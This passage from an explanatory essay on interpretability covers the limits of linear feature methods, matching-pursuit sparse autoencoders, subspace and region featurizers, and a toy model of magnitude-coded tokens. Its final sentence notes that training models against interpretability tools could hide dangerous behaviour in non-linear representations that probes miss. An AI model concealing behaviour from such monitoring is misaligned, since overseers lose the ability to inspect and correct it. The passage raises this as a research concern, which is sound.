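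Linear maps need checking as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how a linear map can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one task, maps that combined a rotation with a more general linear transformation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided researchers check whether the pathways they find are spurious.

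### Extracting one component at a time

Another option is to keep the assumption that an activation is a sum of directions, but to give up the assumption that one can read all their strengths at once. An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes every strength in parallel. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by Valérie Costa and colleagues, replaces this step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. With learned directions D₁, D₂ and so on, all of length 1, it works as follows:

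1. Set the remainder r to the activation, minus a learned constant.
2. Find the direction Dⱼ that has the largest dot product with r.
3. Add this dot product to the strength of direction j.
4. Subtract (Dⱼ·r)Dⱼ from r.
5. Return to step 2, until r is small enough or a set number of steps has passed.

Each step is a projection of r. But r depends on which directions the algorithm has already removed, so the final strengths can depend on the activation in ways that no single matrix could reproduce.

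This is close to peeling and has a similar advantage when token vectors overlap. For example, suppose the sequence is b, a, c, where c has a scale of only 0.16, and a fourth token, d, has a dot product of 0.3 with b and 0 with the others. A measurement along d's vector gives 0.3 even though d is absent, which is more than a measurement along c's vector gives. Once the algorithm has subtracted b, the measurement for d drops to zero, and the algorithm then finds a and c, in that order.

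Matching pursuit can't decode b, a, a, however. It finds b with strength 1, then a with strength 0.56, and nothing is left. Costa and colleagues prove that each step removes everything along the chosen direction, so the two copies of a disappear together. Peeling would subtract only 0.4 and then find the second a. To do the same, the autoencoder would need the scale for each position.

Costa and colleagues designed the matching-pursuit autoencoder mainly for hierarchies, such as "animal" with the children "dog" and "cat". They expected directions from different levels of a hierarchy to be orthogonal and those within a level to overlap. They tested it on artificial data built from 20 known directions, with 11 parents and nine children split evenly among three of the parents. Ordinary autoencoders tended to merge the children's directions with those of their parents. A variant designed for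 hierarchies sometimes avoided this but distorted the relations between siblings. The matching-pursuit autoencoder recovered all the directions when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered them only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the levels apart but lost the similarity between siblings.

On four image models, the matching pursuit autoencoder reproduced activations more accurately than the other autoencoders did with the same number of active directions. In models that place images and captions in a shared space, it also found many directions that responded to both images and text, while ordinary autoencoders mostly found directions that responded to only one of the two.

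It also lets researchers choose the number of active directions after training, because further steps can't increase the error. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the error also fell steadily on the image model DINOv2, while the error of autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU levelled off.

The evidence from language models is preliminary. Costa and colleagues tested one four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. They trained the matching-pursuit autoencoder with 100 active directions per activation, and its error kept falling when they allowed more. The error of an autoencoder that always keeps a fixed number of directions rose sharply beyond 100.

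Costa and colleagues suggest that their method, matching pursuit, may recover some of the features that Engels and colleagues thought ordinary autoencoders could not reach. Its lower reconstruction error is weak evidence for this, because matching pursuit also copes better with interference between ordinary linear features and could reduce error without finding any non-linear ones. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their autoencoder is superior, and they note that choosing the best option at each step may not give the best overall result and that the method may work poorly on data without a hierarchy.

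### Subspaces and regions

Other methods replace single directions with larger units. Block-sparse featurizers, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2026, assign each concept a block of several dimensions. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), they recover curved arrangements of visual concepts, but the coordinates within a block are fixed only up to rotation. A block could recover the circle of weekdays, for example, but not which axis runs through Monday. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), Huang and Hahn divide the whole activation space into several subspaces without labelled examples.

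*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with a few directions along which activations vary, because language model activations spread over many dimensions overall but vary in only a few near any given point. A curve fits this description because a short stretch of it is almost straight. The paper also describes 2025 work by Tiblias and colleagues, who found curved features that matter for particular tasks and measured their causal effects.

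These methods suit circles and curves better than magnitude codes. A subspace for the token "a" would contain its contributions from every position, all on one line. A method based on regions could recover the first token, because that token determines roughly where the activation lies. To recover the second token, it would have to split each region again. With 30 tokens, it would need 900 regions for two positions and about 20 trillion for nine. A method that repeatedly finds a token and subtracts its contribution needs only the 30 token vectors and the scales.

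### How much depends on linearity

Chris Olah worries much less about multi-dimensional features than about a failure of addition or scaling. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he writes that multi-dimensional features might even make interpretability work easier, while such a failure would send researchers "back to the drawing board" on questions such as how to understand a network's weights.

In a linear code, the dot product of a neuron's weights with a feature's direction gives the feature's effect on the neuron per unit of the feature's strength. In the toy model, the weights alone aren't enough to tell what a neuron detects. For example, a neuron with the weights (1, 0, 0) responds to the token a. While the network repeats b, a, a, this neuron first helps to detect the a in second place and, one step later, the a in third place. Which one it helps to detect depends on how many tokens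 the network has already subtracted.

Csordás and colleagues are more worried that researchers who use only linear methods will miss concepts and mechanisms that models have learned. The intervention methods they review change whole activations, single entries, linear subspaces or directions from a sparse autoencoder, and they call non-linear codes "woefully underexplored". They hope their counterexample will persuade researchers to look beyond linear methods.

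Lewis Smith has the broader concern that some complex behaviours might have no corresponding feature for researchers to find, linear or otherwise. A chess program can rank moves by an explicit rule, but it can also rank them by searching through possible continuations, without representing such a rule anywhere. If a language model produced a behaviour through a similar process, there might be no feature for it. Smith thinks safety work shouldn't neglect this possibility. He still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploration, as approximations rather than a list of the model's true variables.

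These dangers are so far hypothetical for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* noted in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. Linear methods can be useful even if the hypothesis is only approximately true. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a 2023 online post by beren, guesses that networks represent features in a way that is about 90 per cent linear. Beren calls the number completely uncalibrated, but argues that understanding 90 per cent of the features would be enormous progress. The post's evidence includes the success of simple edits and the fact that erasing a linear subspace can often remove a concept, though one reply cites research in which non-linear methods could still extract a concept after attempts to erase it.

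The percentage a method misses also depends on whether it is a percentage of variance or of tokens. In the toy model with three random tokens, the first token accounts for 84 per cent of the variance of the activations, and a linear probe can always identify it. The network is therefore mostly linear when measured by variance, but the probe cannot identify the other two tokens.

Linear methods are therefore more reliable for finding a feature than for ruling one out. If a probe detects false statements and interventions confirm that the model uses the same direction, the probe is useful however the model stores everything else. But when a probe finds nothing, the model may still store the feature in another form. According to the post, this could become more likely if developers trained models against their interpretability tools, because training might push dangerous behaviour into non-linear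 representations that the tools don't detect.
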